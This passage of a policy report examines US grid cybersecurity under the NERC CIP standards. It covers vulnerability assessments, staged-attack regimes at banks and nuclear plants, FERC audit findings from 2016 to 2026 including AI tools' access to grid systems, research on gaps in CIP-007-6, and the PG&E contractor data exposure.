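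A paper assessment could catch rule 3 in the example above, because the fault is visible in the file. It would probably miss a laptop plugged into a control network but left off the diagram. A network scan should find the laptop if it is switched on and responds to the scan. A scan may miss a device on a serial cable, an older type of connection that doesn't carry ordinary network traffic. In 2018, FERC staff suggested that assessments should consider converters that let someone on the network reconfigure a serial-connected device.

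Results also depend on whether the scanner logs in. Without a login, a scanner detects the services a machine offers to the network. With a valid login, it can read the list of installed software and find an outdated program that offers no network service. In 2021, FERC staff recommended scans with logins, but R3 doesn't require them.

Part 3.1 lets a utility choose between a paper and an active assessment, and Part 3.2 covers only high-impact systems, so a utility can assess a medium-impact substation on paper every time and never scan it. NERC's *CIP-010-5*, the approved successor, keeps this choice. One of its examples of evidence for the 15-month assessment is a document that lists the date, the controls assessed and the method, but includes no output from any tool.

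A scan of a test environment is better at finding flaws in the approved design than at finding mistakes people have made since, because under the current version the test environment must model the approved configuration of the live system. If a technician opened a port on the live server without approval, the port will be closed on the test copy and the scan will miss the problem. The utility must document how the two environments differ, but it can document only the differences it knows about.

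An active assessment of a new device can catch a factory password or an unneeded service before an intruder can reach it. The utility may skip the assessment in an emergency covered by the standards, or if the new device replaces one of the same type and its configuration follows an existing one. The replacement exception saves time when a utility swaps a failed server, but it also allows a flaw in the existing configuration to pass to each replacement without a new assessment.

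From July 2028, utilities can offer reports from automated systems, such as a quarantine network that checks a machine before admitting it. The "per system capability" wording will also apply to the 36-month assessment.

### Who does the assessment, and what the auditor checks

R3 does not specify who must perform an assessment. A utility can use its own engineers, including the people who configured the systems, or hire a contractor. FERC staff described a utility that had a contractor run the scans, review the results and decide which weaknesses to fix first, all without the utility's involvement. A contractor can rate a flaw by its general severity, but the utility's engineers know which server can open circuit breakers. FERC staff recommended that utilities and their contractors meet regularly to set priorities together.

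The auditor reviews a vulnerability assessment after the utility has carried it out. Under requests that NERC reworded in 2022, the utility must supply, for each sampled device, proof that each assessment was done on time, the documented results, and an action plan with its planned date and current status. For a new device, the utility must supply proof of the scan or of the exception it used. The auditor does not need to scan anything, and may not notice if, for example, half the devices never answered the utility's scan.

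Part 3.4 is also lenient about repairs. The utility must set a date for completing the plan and track its progress, but the rule sets no maximum time. If a scan found a factory password on 12 relays, the utility could plan to change it at the next maintenance visit, two years away. An auditor might raise this as an area of concern but would struggle to find a violation in the text. FERC staff asked in 2020 for better documentation of remediation plans, which suggests that some utilities were not meeting even the documentation requirement.

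Auditors may not reach R3 at all, since it is absent from NERC's priority list for 2027.

### Where the standards stop

In both version 4 and version 5, the four parts of R3 call for assessments, results and action plans. None requires a staged attack, so nobody has to exploit a weakness, move from one machine to another or try to get past the staff who watch the network. A utility may hire attackers voluntarily, and could presumably count their scanning towards an active assessment.

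The other enforceable CIP standards don't require a staged attack either. CIP-008 requires utilities to test their incident response plans, but a tabletop exercise is enough. NERC also runs GridEx, a large voluntary exercise held every two years, in which utilities respond to a fictional attack. Nobody attacks the participants' networks.

A vulnerability assessment lists weaknesses separately. For example, it might list an over-broad firewall rule, a password shared by two servers, and a login log that staff read every two weeks. An engineer could rate each one as moderate, but an attacker could use the rule to reach the first server, the password to log in to the second, and the gap between log reviews to work undisturbed. A staged attack tests whether the weaknesses can be combined like this and whether anyone notices.

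### Staged attacks on banks

The Bank of England started its programme, CBEST, in 2014 for firms whose failure could disturb the UK financial system. The regulators choose the firms, and each firm pays for its own test. One accredited company studies which criminals or states might attack the firm and how they work. Another accredited company then imitates those attackers against the live systems behind the firm's most important services. Only a small control group inside the firm knows about the test, so the security staff must spot and respond to the attack as if it were real.

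In 2018, the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, which national authorities could choose to adopt. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) made such tests compulsory from January 2025 for firms that the authorities select. Each selected firm must normally undergo a test at least every three years, on the live systems that support several or all of its critical functions. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders review the attack together to find what the defenders missed.

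DORA also limits who may carry out the staged attacks. The most significant banks must hire outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority approves, but must hire outside testers for every third test. The threat intelligence must always come from an outside company.

The testers aim for agreed targets, such as gaining the ability to send a payment. If they get stuck, the control group can give them a "leg-up", such as a login or a computer on the internal network, so that they can also test the later defences. Neither CBEST nor TIBER-EU has a pass mark. Each test produces an account of how far the testers got, what help they needed and what the defenders noticed, and the authorities then oversee a plan to fix the weaknesses.

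If testers reach the payment system after the firm has given them a login as a leg-up, they have shown that the inner defences are weak but not that an outsider could have got that far. However, a determined group could spend a year trying to steal such a login, while the testers have about three months.

Individual test results are confidential, but the UK authorities publish anonymised summaries. Recurring problems include weak passwords, excessive access rights, poorly configured or unpatched systems, weak monitoring and staff whom the testers could deceive. CIP auditors check several of the same subjects through records. Testers continue to find these problems at financial firms even though those firms also keep records and are closely supervised. The summaries describe themes and give little basis for calculating how often the testers succeeded.

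The design has other weaknesses. The firm's control group knows about the test months ahead, helps set the scope and chooses the testers. It may prefer a scope that avoids embarrassment, so the authorities review the scope. The testers must also stay within the law and avoid damage, so they can't bribe or threaten an employee, though a criminal group or a state might. A test can also disrupt live services, and the control group can stop it if that risk becomes too high.

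### Mock assaults on nuclear plants

The Energy Policy Act of 2005, which gave FERC its authority over grid reliability, also required mock assaults at US nuclear power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, must evaluate their security with these "force-on-force" exercises at least every three years. The exercises test guards, barriers and alarms, but the attackers do not try to break into the plant's computers.

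The NRC's "design basis threat" describes the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat, including their weapons and training. The details are not public. NRC inspectors study the plant's defences, work through possible attacks with its staff and choose scenarios. A trained adversary team then attacks at full speed, using laser equipment instead of live ammunition, while guards who are not in the exercise protect the plant.

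Each plant has lists of equipment called target sets. Destroying everything in one set could damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. The defenders succeed if they stop the attacking team before it completes the simulated destruction of a set. This gives a much clearer result than a bank test does. The NRC rates each exercise as effective, marginal, ineffective or indeterminate. If inspectors find a serious weakness, the plant must put protection in place before the inspectors leave.

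The NRC reports to Congress every year, and the public version of the report gives overall results but withholds details useful to an attacker. In an earlier programme that ran through the 1990s, mock attackers exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half of the plants, even though the plants had advance notice of the exercises. These plants already had approved security plans, so the exercises found problems that inspecting the plans had not prevented.

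In 2003 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, criticised the old exercises because some plants had used the advance notice to put more guards on duty than usual, and the attackers had sometimes carried unrealistic weapons such as rubber guns. The later programme has better equipment and a professional adversary team. Plants still get notice because they need two sets of guards, and a surprise assault with realistic-looking weapons could kill someone.

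The choice of attackers caused another dispute. In 2004 the industry's trade association hired Wackenhut, a security company, to supply the adversary team. Wackenhut also supplied the guards at about half of the country's plants, so its attackers would often be testing its own guards. The 2005 law required the NRC to mitigate such conflicts of interest.

The exercises measure success only against the threat that the NRC has defined. NRC regulations do not require plants to withstand an attack by an enemy foreign government, so a plant can get the best rating without showing that it could stop such an attack.

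### The argument over live grid systems

Utilities' main objection to staged attacks is that control equipment can fail under traffic that would not affect an office computer. Duggan's *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (2005), written at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, describes several such accidents. A simple scan to identify the machines on a network made a robotic arm about nine feet long swing round. A scan at a chip factory froze a control system and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. At a gas company, testers assigned to the office network strayed into the control system and locked it up, which stopped the company from sending gas through its pipelines for four hours.

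According to FERC's *2024 Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2024), utilities' staff told federal auditors that some of their newer firewalls could fail "closed", blocking all traffic, including the traffic operators need to run the grid. An attack that crashed one of these firewalls could leave a control room unable to manage its substations. A utility can't undo a blackout or quickly replace a large transformer.

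FERC considered live testing when it approved the first CIP standards in 2008. After utilities objected that it could disrupt operations, FERC settled for active assessments, which utilities could perform on test systems if they documented how those systems differed from the live ones. Part 3.2 of CIP-010 still follows that compromise.

The objection is convincing for old controllers and relays in service, but it applies only to the last stage of an intrusion. In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Months earlier, they had got into office computers through malicious email attachments. They collected passwords, logged in to the control networks remotely and opened circuit breakers with the operators' own software. Testers could have imitated most of this without sending unusual traffic to any controller.

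A utility could therefore let testers attack its live office network and remote-access systems but require them to stop once they could log in to a control system. They could then continue from the same position on a test copy of that system, much as bank testers continue after being given help to get past an obstacle. The nuclear exercises make a similar compromise, because the attackers move through the real site and face real guards but only simulate destroying equipment. A utility could also let testers work on a standby control server during planned maintenance if engineers first isolated it from the grid.

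These methods leave gaps. A test copy will not contain unapproved changes made to the live system, and operators may not react to an attack on the copy as they would to a real one. Small utilities may not have a test copy. But active assessments have the same drawbacks. An attack on the live office network would at least test the firewall, the remote logins and the people who monitor them under realistic conditions.

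Enforcement may be a greater obstacle to requiring staged attacks than engineering. If testers got through rule 3 in the example, the report the utility had paid for would be evidence of a possible violation, and auditors could ask for it. Bank supervisors also see the results of banks' tests, but they use them mainly to agree on repairs. NERC treats minor lapses without a penalty, which offers some reassurance, but a successful route into a control centre might not count as minor. A rule requiring staged attacks would therefore need to set out in advance how enforcement staff would treat violations that testers found. Otherwise, utilities would have a reason to ask for easy tests.

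## Audits led by federal staff, 2016 to 2026

FERC leaves most CIP audits to the regional entities, but its own staff have led a few every year since fiscal 2016, which began in October 2015. Staff from NERC and the regional entities take part. These audits don't include staged attacks. The results for individual utilities are confidential, but FERC publishes a yearly report of anonymised lessons, one of the few public accounts of what CIP auditors find.

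### How federal staff run an audit

FERC outlines its audit method in its 2025 report. Staff first send data requests, then hold webinars and calls about the audit's scope, the utility's answers and any compliance concerns. During virtual and on-site visits, they interview the utility's technical experts, managers and the employees who handle daily compliance. They also watch employees demonstrate their work, inspect several sites and observe devices in operation, including some the utility has rated low impact. For certain requirements, they examine a sample.

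In the 2023 and 2024 reports, staff described these field inspections as remote. The word is missing from the 2025 report, so staff may have gone back to inspecting equipment in person. This would be an improvement, because a utility employee usually decides where to point the camera during a remote inspection.

Regional audits follow much the same steps and test utilities against the same standards, but FERC audits only "several" utilities a year and doesn't explain in its reports how it chooses them. A regional entity writes a report on one utility, while FERC staff write for the whole industry and cover both compliance problems and voluntary advice. The staff's views don't bind FERC's commissioners.

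### 2023: hidden hosts and unreported malware

According to FERC's 2023 report, some utilities had included virtual machines in their lists of systems but left out the hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical computer. An intruder who takes over a hypervisor can control every virtual machine on it. FERC staff want utilities to give a hypervisor the same rating as the highest-rated virtual machine it manages.

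Other utilities had found malware and not reported it. One found it on a grid system but decided that the system was not compromised, because it was isolated and the malware couldn't contact its operators. Another found malicious code in a recycle bin and reasoned that someone would have to open the file to activate it. A third found malware on a low-impact system only because NERC and the federal cybersecurity agency had warned about it, and didn't report it because the system was still working. Staff concluded that all three should have reported what they found. A utility with a short incident list may therefore have detected intrusions but decided they didn't qualify as incidents.

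Some utilities let every type of ICMP message through the firewalls at their control centres' perimeters without recording why. Engineers use ICMP to "ping" a machine to check whether it answers. In some cases, grid devices could ping an internet address. Staff were concerned about outbound traffic as well as inbound, because malware inside the perimeter may try to contact a machine outside for instructions, and the firewall should block the attempt.

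### 2024: divided control centres and missing paperwork

In 2024, FERC staff found that some utilities had divided one control centre into several to avoid the medium-impact requirements. Each part controlled less than 1,500 megawatts (MW) of generation, but all the parts shared a building and infrastructure, and only electronic access controls separated them. The standards let a utility separate the systems of different generating units at one power station this way, but not those of a control centre, which NERC defines as "one or more facilities". An intruder who reached a shared backup system might be able to affect every part.

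Staff also found software inventories that omitted browser extensions or programs that were installed but disabled. A utility that doesn't know it has an extension won't look for patches to it. Other utilities had given people access to sensitive information they didn't need, or had let employees print network diagrams without making sure that they stored and destroyed the copies safely. The utilities with the printed diagrams had policies for handling such information but had not fully followed them, so an auditor who read only the policies would have missed the problem.

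One finding from that year concerned CIP-012, which requires utilities to plan how they will protect operating data sent between control centres. Some utilities had left the link between their main and backup centres out of the plan because the backup server only received periodic copies and wasn't processing live data. Staff decided that the plan should cover the link. In some of these cases, the utility had already protected the link well enough and had only failed to document it.

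### 2025: over 500 small generators

The first lesson in FERC's 2025 report concerns how utilities apply the 1,500 MW threshold. A utility adds up the highest capacity figures from the previous 12 months for the generators that a control centre operates in one interconnection. Some utilities had wrongly left out small generators and batteries connected to local distribution networks.

The mistake is understandable because the CIP standards don't cover local distribution and generally apply to a generator only if it exceeds 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA) or belongs to a plant that exceeds 75 MVA. But the criterion for control centres refers to generation resources in general and has no minimum size. When operators run small generators from the same control centre as large plants, the utility must count the small ones too.

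Staff found utilities that operated over 500 small generators with a combined capacity of more than 1,700 MVA in one interconnection. If the totals were exactly 500 generators and 1,700 MVA, the average would be 3.4 MVA, far too small for the standards to cover the generators individually. The 1,500 MW threshold measures real power, the power that does useful work, and a generator's rating in MVA is usually somewhat higher than its rating in MW. A total of 1,700 MVA reaches the threshold if the ratio of MW to MVA is at least about 0.88. FERC describes its 1,700 MVA figure as "real power", so the small generators alone probably exceeded the threshold.

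Suppose such a control centre runs 600 MW of large power stations, as well as small generators that can supply 1,700 MW. If the utility counts only the large stations, its total is below the 1,500 MW threshold and it rates the centre low. The correct total is 2,300 MW, so the centre should rate at least medium.

If the centre has the wrong rating, the rules on patches, departing staff and vulnerability assessments do not apply to it, and auditors may never sample its devices. An intruder who took over the operators' screens might still be able to disconnect 2,300 MW, more than two large nuclear reactors produce.

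To catch this error, auditors need to know everything the operators can control, including anything the utility has not listed. FERC staff noticed that some utilities ran both small generators and large plants from the same control centre with the same people. A visit or an interview with an operator could easily reveal this.

A utility might respond by moving control of the small generators to a separate building with its own operators. FERC's reasoning depends on the shared control centre, so the original centre could then qualify for a low rating. The new centre might fall outside the standards if it ran only small generators, although an intruder there could disconnect as much capacity as before.

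FERC staff had already warned about this in 2017, when they told utilities to count all the generation they owned, whether or not the standards covered it. Mistakes in identifying systems or rating them appear in eight of the ten yearly reports from 2017 to 2026 and account for six of the 15 lessons since 2023.

### 2025: contractors and cloud services

One audited utility handed most of its CIP compliance programme to a contractor without checking that the contractor carried it out. Another relied on a vendor to test its door-access system every 24 months. The vendor missed the deadline, and the utility had no reliable way of finding out. FERC staff recommended writing clear contracts, monitoring contractors' work, and keeping contractors' staff, equipment and data within the continental United States.

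Cloud services create a harder problem, because the standards were written when utilities kept these systems on their own premises. Staff found one utility using a cloud service to control its doors, and another using one to check the identity of people who logged in remotely to devices inside the electronic perimeter. Neither had a written agreement with its provider on responsibilities and security controls, and neither could prove compliance with CIP-004 and CIP-010.

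Even a careful utility would struggle to produce this evidence. It may be unable to confirm background checks on the provider's employees. Providers often don't disclose the underlying configuration, so the utility can't record an approved baseline. Providers are also unlikely to let customers scan their systems. Some vendors had told utilities that their services complied with the CIP standards. The services controlled access to doors, as CIP-006 requires, but could not satisfy several other standards.

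Utilities can use cloud services for low-impact systems. Some ran into compliance problems when they added equipment that raised the rating to medium. Staff think a utility probably cannot currently prove compliance for cloud services that control access to medium-impact or high-impact systems. NERC has a project to revise the standards.

These findings mainly concern missing evidence. A large cloud provider may well protect a login service better than a small utility could, but the auditor can't verify this from the utility's records because the provider won't disclose the necessary evidence to the utility.

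### 2026: unregistered plants and shared control

FERC released its latest report on 13 October 2026. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* summarises the report's three lessons. The first is about new plants, such as solar farms, wind farms and batteries, that connect to the grid through power electronics. Auditors found several that were selling power above the size threshold before anyone had identified and rated their computer systems. Some of the owners had not yet registered with NERC.

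The owners had misunderstood when their duties began. NERC expects the owner of a plant built in phases to register once the capacity in commercial operation crosses the threshold, but several owners were waiting until they had finished every phase. A solar farm that adds 50 MVA every six months until it reaches 200 MVA passes the 75 MVA threshold with its second phase, so an owner who waits for the fourth will register a year late. One company in FERC's audits had operated above the threshold for more than a year before registering.

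A single plant of this size would normally be rated low impact, so the missing protections may have been fairly basic. The larger problem for oversight is that regional entities choose whom to audit from their registers, so they would not select an unregistered owner.

The second lesson also concerns a rating error. According to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*, staff found two control centres that each ran generation for several registered companies. An unregistered parent company operated one, and a shared contractor operated the other. Each registered company rated its own systems low, although the combined generation met the criteria for medium.

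If four companies each had 500 MW, for example, each would be well below the threshold, but the shared centre would control 2,000 MW. An auditor who examined one company's calculation could find it correct and miss the error unless someone asked who else used the centre.

### AI tools as an audit finding

The third lesson of 2026 covers AI tools. FERC staff call them "super intelligence" tools and give ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot as examples. Staff found these tools increasingly embedded in environments that fall under the CIP standards. Utilities generally controlled them, but varied in how they handled the tools' access to grid systems and sensitive information. Staff linked the subject to CIP-004's requirements for granting and removing access and protecting information.

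Ampyx Cyber points out that after a utility approves a tool, the vendor may add features, someone may connect the tool to new data, or the model may change while the product keeps its name. For example, a utility might approve an assistant to summarise emails, and a later update might let it search shared folders that contain network diagrams. The list of approved users would stay the same, so an auditor who checked only that list would miss the change. An auditor could also miss a change when checking the baseline records that CIP-010 requires, since a vendor can update its model without altering anything in them.

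Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy, suggests that utilities reopen a tool's approval when its permissions, connections or model version change, and keep records of the permissions before and after. This is not a new requirement.

### What "most" can mean

Every year from 2023 to 2026, FERC staff concluded that most of the protections they examined met the mandatory requirements, but that potential noncompliance and security risks remained. FERC had announced the same main conclusion for the fiscal 2021 audits, and *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission staff issue report based on Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Randolph, 2019) reported it for the 2019 audits. The wording of the 2023, 2024 and 2025 reports is almost identical, so it doesn't show whether compliance improved.

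The conclusion that most "processes and procedures" met the requirements does not show how many utilities or devices did. Suppose staff check 30 procedures at each of eight utilities, and 16 of the 240 fall short. "Most" is accurate whether all 16 failures are at one utility or each utility has two, because 93 per cent of the procedures meet the requirements either way. In the second case, however, no utility has a clean audit. "Most" would also be accurate if only 55 per cent of the procedures met the requirements.

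In early 2026, a regional report from WECC described an unnamed utility that had a limited understanding of its duties, missing or outdated documents and inadequate internal controls. FERC could audit a utility like this in any year and still reach the same overall conclusion, so its summary can hide problems at individual utilities.

FERC doesn't publish the number of utilities it audits either. In its order on CIP-003-11, in the Federal Register (2026), FERC counted 1,673 affected companies in the United States, so even ten audits a year would reach only 0.6 per cent of them. If staff chose eight utilities at random and found an error at two, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all utilities with an error would run from about 3 to 65 per cent. That range would not apply if staff chose utilities they considered risky.

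The closest figures to a failure rate are the violation counts in FERC's 2023 report. From 2017 to 2021, FERC received filings on 39 violations of the rating requirement, 32 of the requirement for electronic perimeters and 19 of the rules on incident plans and reporting. All three counts trended downward. These cases came to FERC through the enforcement process, not its own audits, and the report doesn't give the number of checks behind them. The decline could reflect better compliance, less monitoring or changes in how regional entities handled minor cases.

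A reader can still learn which errors occur in practice and which ones federal staff think other utilities should know about. The small-generator error returned after eight years, which suggests that publishing a warning doesn't eliminate a problem, although different utilities may have been at fault. None of the 15 lessons since 2023 is mainly about late patches or departed employees' accounts, but a subject's absence is weaker evidence of what occurs in practice, because staff may have preferred newer subjects.

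### Weaknesses that auditors cannot cite

In every report from 2023 to 2026, FERC staff also recommended practices that the standards don't require. For example, CIP-013 requires a utility to assess the security risks of buying from a vendor, but it doesn't require the utility's plan to cover contracts already in force when the standard took effect or, except in limited circumstances, to include a response to the risks. A utility could therefore record that a vendor is dangerous, do nothing more and still comply. In 2023, staff found utilities that had not planned responses to the risks they identified.

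In 2024, FERC staff discussed a similar issue with newer firewalls that can fail by blocking all traffic. Such a failure could disrupt grid operations within 15 minutes, but the standards classify firewalls as protective equipment, not grid systems, so a utility could follow the rules and still protect them too lightly. Staff suggested that utilities voluntarily apply some of the rules for grid systems to these firewalls, including the rules on recovery plans.

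Earlier advice includes locking server racks and limiting how many systems one person can be logged in to at the same time. The login limit could slow an intruder with a stolen password, but it remains voluntary. FERC can order NERC to change a standard, so staff who keep seeing the same weakness can report it to people who can act on it.

### How NERC checks the regional entities

NERC oversees the regional entities' audit work, partly by periodically auditing their compliance programmes. It also re-examines some of their audits of utilities, as it did with some that began in 2024.

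A review of the regional auditors' file can show that an auditor accepted weak evidence or failed to explain a finding. It is less likely to reveal that a control centre has the wrong rating, because the file may not include the generators that the utility left out. FERC staff collect their own evidence from the utility and question its employees, so they have a better chance of finding what an earlier audit missed.

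## What a utility can pass an audit and still have wrong

Auditors can miss a violation, and a utility that meets every requirement can still be easy to attack. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) looked for weaknesses that would remain even if an organisation followed its security standard perfectly.

### Reading three standards line by line

The researchers chose three US standards: IRS Publication 1075, which protects federal tax data; PCI DSS, which covers payment cards; and CIP-007-6, which covers the security of individual grid systems. Six people averaging 14 years' experience in digital security read the tax standard independently. They logged every passage that could leave a system insecure if someone followed it exactly, and kept a problem only if all six agreed on it. Four of them then read CIP-007-6 in the same way, and three read PCI DSS. Their agreement,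 corrected for chance, was about 0.8 for each standard on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is high for this kind of work.

They rated each problem by how often it was likely to occur and how much damage it could do, and combined the two into a risk level. They then showed 49 of the 148 problems, including nearly all the most serious ones, to four outside experts. An expert "confirmed" a problem if he had seen it in practice, and called it "plausible" if he had not but thought it could occur elsewhere.

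| | Tax data (Publication 1075) | Payment cards (PCI DSS) | Grid systems (CIP-007-6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls examined | 309 | 851 | 79 |
| Problems found | 81 | 46 | 21 |
| Extremely high risk | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| High risk | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| Moderate risk | 32 | 22 | 6 |
| Low risk | 34 | 16 | 10 |
| Problems shown to experts | 20 | 20 | 9 |
| Confirmed | 17 | 18 | 1 |
| Plausible | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Rejected | 2 | 0 | 1 |

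About half of the problems (76) were processes described in too little detail to carry out securely. Another 45 would create the conditions for a data breach, 24 were ambiguities, and three were rules that nobody could enforce as written.

The experts confirmed 36 of the 49 problems they saw, but only one of the 36 concerned the grid. Only one expert judged the CIP-007-6 problems. He had assessed grid security for 20 years and had helped write many of the CIP standards, so he may have been inclined to defend them. He also objected, fairly, that the researchers had read CIP-007-6 alone, and that other CIP standards cover some of the gaps.

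Stevens and colleagues call CIP-007-6 the strongest of the three standards. It has the fewest problems in total, but it is also by far the shortest. It has about 27 problems per 100 controls, compared with 26 for the tax standard and five for PCI DSS. The comparison is rough because one control can be a sentence and another a whole programme.

Twenty of the 21 problems in CIP-007-6 were under-defined processes. Seven problems involved vague terms such as "when feasible" or "unnecessary", and in all 21 the text didn't specify who was responsible for the action. FERC would regard some of this vagueness as intended, because it describes the CIP standards in the Federal Register as "results-based", meaning they don't prescribe a technology or method. A detailed method that suited a new server might be useless for a 20-year-old relay. The count of 21 therefore probably overstates the number of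 drafting mistakes, although an auditor still has to decide what "unnecessary" means.

CIP-007-6 requires users to prove their identity only "where technically feasible", so a compliant utility can keep using an old device that has no password. The replacement wording, "per system capability", also allows this.

### Patches that nobody has tested

The researchers gave their only "extremely high" rating for CIP-007-6 to Part 2.1, on the patch process. They found no rule in any CIP standard that required a utility to maintain a realistic test environment for patches. A utility could therefore install a patch directly on a live control system, and a resulting crash could cut power to a hospital. The lack of a test environment can also help an intruder, because engineers who can't test a patch safely have a good reason to postpone it.

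This finding shows how someone who reads one standard at a time can miss a requirement. Under Part 1.5 of CIP-010, a utility must test changes to a high-impact system before making them, where technically feasible, and a new patch counts as a change. The utility can use a test environment, or it can test on the live system in a way that minimises harm. The researchers were right that it doesn't have to maintain a test environment, but they overlooked the duty to test.

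Part 1.5 doesn't apply to medium-impact systems. A utility must still check that a change has not weakened these systems' security controls, but it can do so after installing the patch. An auditor at a medium-impact substation could therefore find complete patch records and have no requirement under which to ask whether the utility had tested the patches before installing them. The approved successor, CIP-010-5, keeps this difference between high- and medium-impact systems.

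### Logs that last 90 days

The expert confirmed only one problem in CIP-007-6, which was that Part 4.3 requires a utility to keep its security event logs for only 90 days. Stevens and colleagues rated this a high risk because skilled intruders can go unnoticed in a network for years. If a utility discovers an intruder after 200 days, it may already have deleted the logs from the first 110, including the record of how the intruder got in. It might then repair the damage without closing the route the intruder used.

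The expert gave two reasons for the short period. Many grid devices can store only limited log data. Most utilities are also reluctant to send their logs to a separate storage system, because that system would be another target for attackers and another device on which auditors could find a violation. Fear of a penalty therefore discourages a measure that would improve security.

The limit is still 90 days in the approved successor to CIP-007-6. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP August 2026 Update Letter* (2026) announces that worksheets for the revised standards are ready, so after July 2028 auditors will still check for 90 days of logs. CIP-015 will add records of traffic inside the network, but utilities will have to keep only the data on activity they have judged anomalous, and a careful intruder may not produce any such activity.

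The expert rejected one finding, about components with no source of patches, because a utility must at least show that no source exists. But he accepted that such a component would very probably stay vulnerable to every flaw published afterwards, which is much the same problem the researchers had described.

He also raised a concern they had not. Smaller facilities have to meet fewer requirements, so attackers could use public information to identify the sites with the fewest mandatory controls, and then look for which controls those sites lack.

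### How the standards bodies responded

Stevens and colleagues tried to report their findings but found that none of the three standards had a channel for this. They contacted the tax agency nine times in three months and received only automated replies. The organisations that catalogue software flaws declined to list the problems because they were not flaws in a particular piece of software.

The payment card body was the most responsive. The next version of its standard already included one of the recommended changes, extending the rules from the part of a network that holds card data to the whole network. The grid expert said that future working groups would discuss the recommendations, but that the next revision was years away. FERC approved the successor to CIP-007-6 in March 2026, six years after the paper appeared.

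A later study, *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022), examined how providers of essential services, including electricity, add their own measures where they think the mandatory ones fall short. FERC staff recommend such measures but can't require them.

### Asset records on a contractor's network

In 2016 a utility broke the rules in a way that its auditors would have struggled to discover. According to a penalty notice that NERC filed with FERC on 28 February 2018, a contractor had copied data from the utility's network to its own without authorisation. Anyone on the internet could then access part of this data without a username or password. The unnamed utility agreed to pay $2.7 million.

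The data included more than 30,000 records of the utility's equipment, with network addresses and server names. Some records covered the systems that managed access to control centres and substations. The contractor's database also exposed usernames and scrambled passwords, which an attacker might have been able to decode. An intruder would still have needed a way into the network, but would have known which machines to look for.

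The notice puts the exposure at 70 days, while E&E News' *Grid regulator hits utility with record $10M fine* (2019) puts it at nearly three months. An independent security researcher found the data and alerted the utility, which then reported itself.

The utility had broken two requirements of CIP-003-3, which has since been retired. R4 required a programme to identify, classify and protect information about critical cyber assets, and R5 required a programme to manage access to that information. These duties are now in CIP-011 and CIP-004. According to a lawyers' account in the National Law Review, CIP penalties of over $1 million were rare and usually followed disturbances in which customers lost power. Nobody lost power here, but the notice listed both violations as a serious or substantial risk.

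NERC and FERC did not name the utility. Mabee (2019), in *Letter to Senate Energy Committee*, describes filing a freedom of information request for the name and appealing the refusal. The Wall Street Journal identified the utility as Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) in August 2018. Until then, other utilities that used the same contractor could not tell from the notice that they should check their own data.

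### Could an audit have found the exposure?

Today's evidence requests would probably not have revealed the copy while it was online. An auditor asks for a list of the places where a utility stores sensitive information, but PG&E could not have listed the contractor's server if it did not know the data was there. The list of people with access would not have helped much either, because the contractor was allowed to use the data and misused that permission. An auditor who compared the list with the authorisation records could have found everything in order.

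Timing would also have been an obstacle. The contractor's server was open for seventy days of a three-year audit period, so even an auditor who knew to test it, and did so on one random day in that period, would have had only about a 6 per cent chance of finding it open. It would have been harder to catch than the single bad device in a random sample, because it would not have been on any list the auditor could sample from.

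An auditor could have noticed weaknesses that made the copy more likely. For example, the contract might not have required the contractor to keep the data on the utility's own systems, or the utility might never have checked what the contractor did with the data. An auditor could also have asked whether the utility would notice someone downloading the whole asset database. The auditor might then have issued a recommendation or an area of concern, but probably wouldn't have found the open server.

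The researcher found the copy by looking from the outside, as an attacker would. A utility could do the same by regularly searching the internet for its own server names and address ranges, but the CIP standards do not require this. CIP-010 vulnerability assessments would not have found the copy, since they cover the utility's own systems.

Ten years later, protecting such information is still a problem. An August presentation on enforcement in ReliabilityFirst's *Risk and Compliance Committee Agenda* (2026) lists it among the region's current priorities and risks, citing problems with access, storage and handling.

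### Who discovers violations

PG&E's case would count as a self-report in enforcement statistics, although an outsider discovered the problem. In the latest national figures, from NERC's *2025 CMEP and ORCP Mid-Year Report* (2025), utilities' own controls found nearly 80 per cent of the possible violations reported in the first half of that year, leaving somewhat more than 170 for audits and all other methods. Outsiders may also have discovered some of the problems in that 80 per cent.

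The report's text gives no separate share for CIP, but CIP violations make up much of the total. RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026) reports that five CIP standards accounted for more than 800 cases in 2025, compared with 89 for the most-reported operations and planning standard. More recent figures from one region are similar. ReliabilityFirst had received 251 violations in 2026 by 23 July, and utilities had reported or logged most of them themselves.

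NERC treats a high volume of self-reports as a sign that utilities are good at detecting their own failures. This may be true, but the share of known failures that audits found can't confirm it, because nobody knows how many failures remain undiscovered.

Suppose utilities find half of all failures, and auditors find a quarter of the rest. Out of 160 failures, utilities would find 80 and auditors 20, and 60 would stay hidden. Now suppose utilities find only a tenth of all failures, and auditors about 3 per cent of the rest. Out of 800 failures, utilities would again find 80 and auditors 20, but 700 would stay hidden. Audits account for 20 per cent of discoveries in both cases. The share is low in the first case because utilities have already found many of the failures, perhaps because they expect an audit, and in the second because neither utilities nor auditors are good at finding them.

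### Data that would separate deterrence from weak detection

Auditors could tell these cases apart by drawing a random sample, recording every failure in it, and only then checking which failures the utility had already found. In the first case the utility would have found roughly half of them, and in the second roughly a tenth. Biologists estimate animal populations similarly, by checking how many of the animals they catch carry a tag from an earlier catch.

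One audit would produce too few failures for a reliable estimate, so NERC would have to combine the results of many. The estimate would also be too optimistic, because utilities and auditors tend to overlook the same things. For example, neither PG&E nor its auditors could see the PG&E data on the contractor's server.

This test would show how well utilities detect failures, but not whether audits are the reason. To find that out, NERC could look at when utilities detect their failures. A sharp rise in self-reports after the 270-day notice would suggest that the audit had prompted a search, and that the utility could have searched earlier. WECC already tracks how long utilities take to notice a violation, and treats this as a measure of their controls. If utilities that expected an imminent audit found their failures in weeks and others took years, the case for deterrence would be much stronger.

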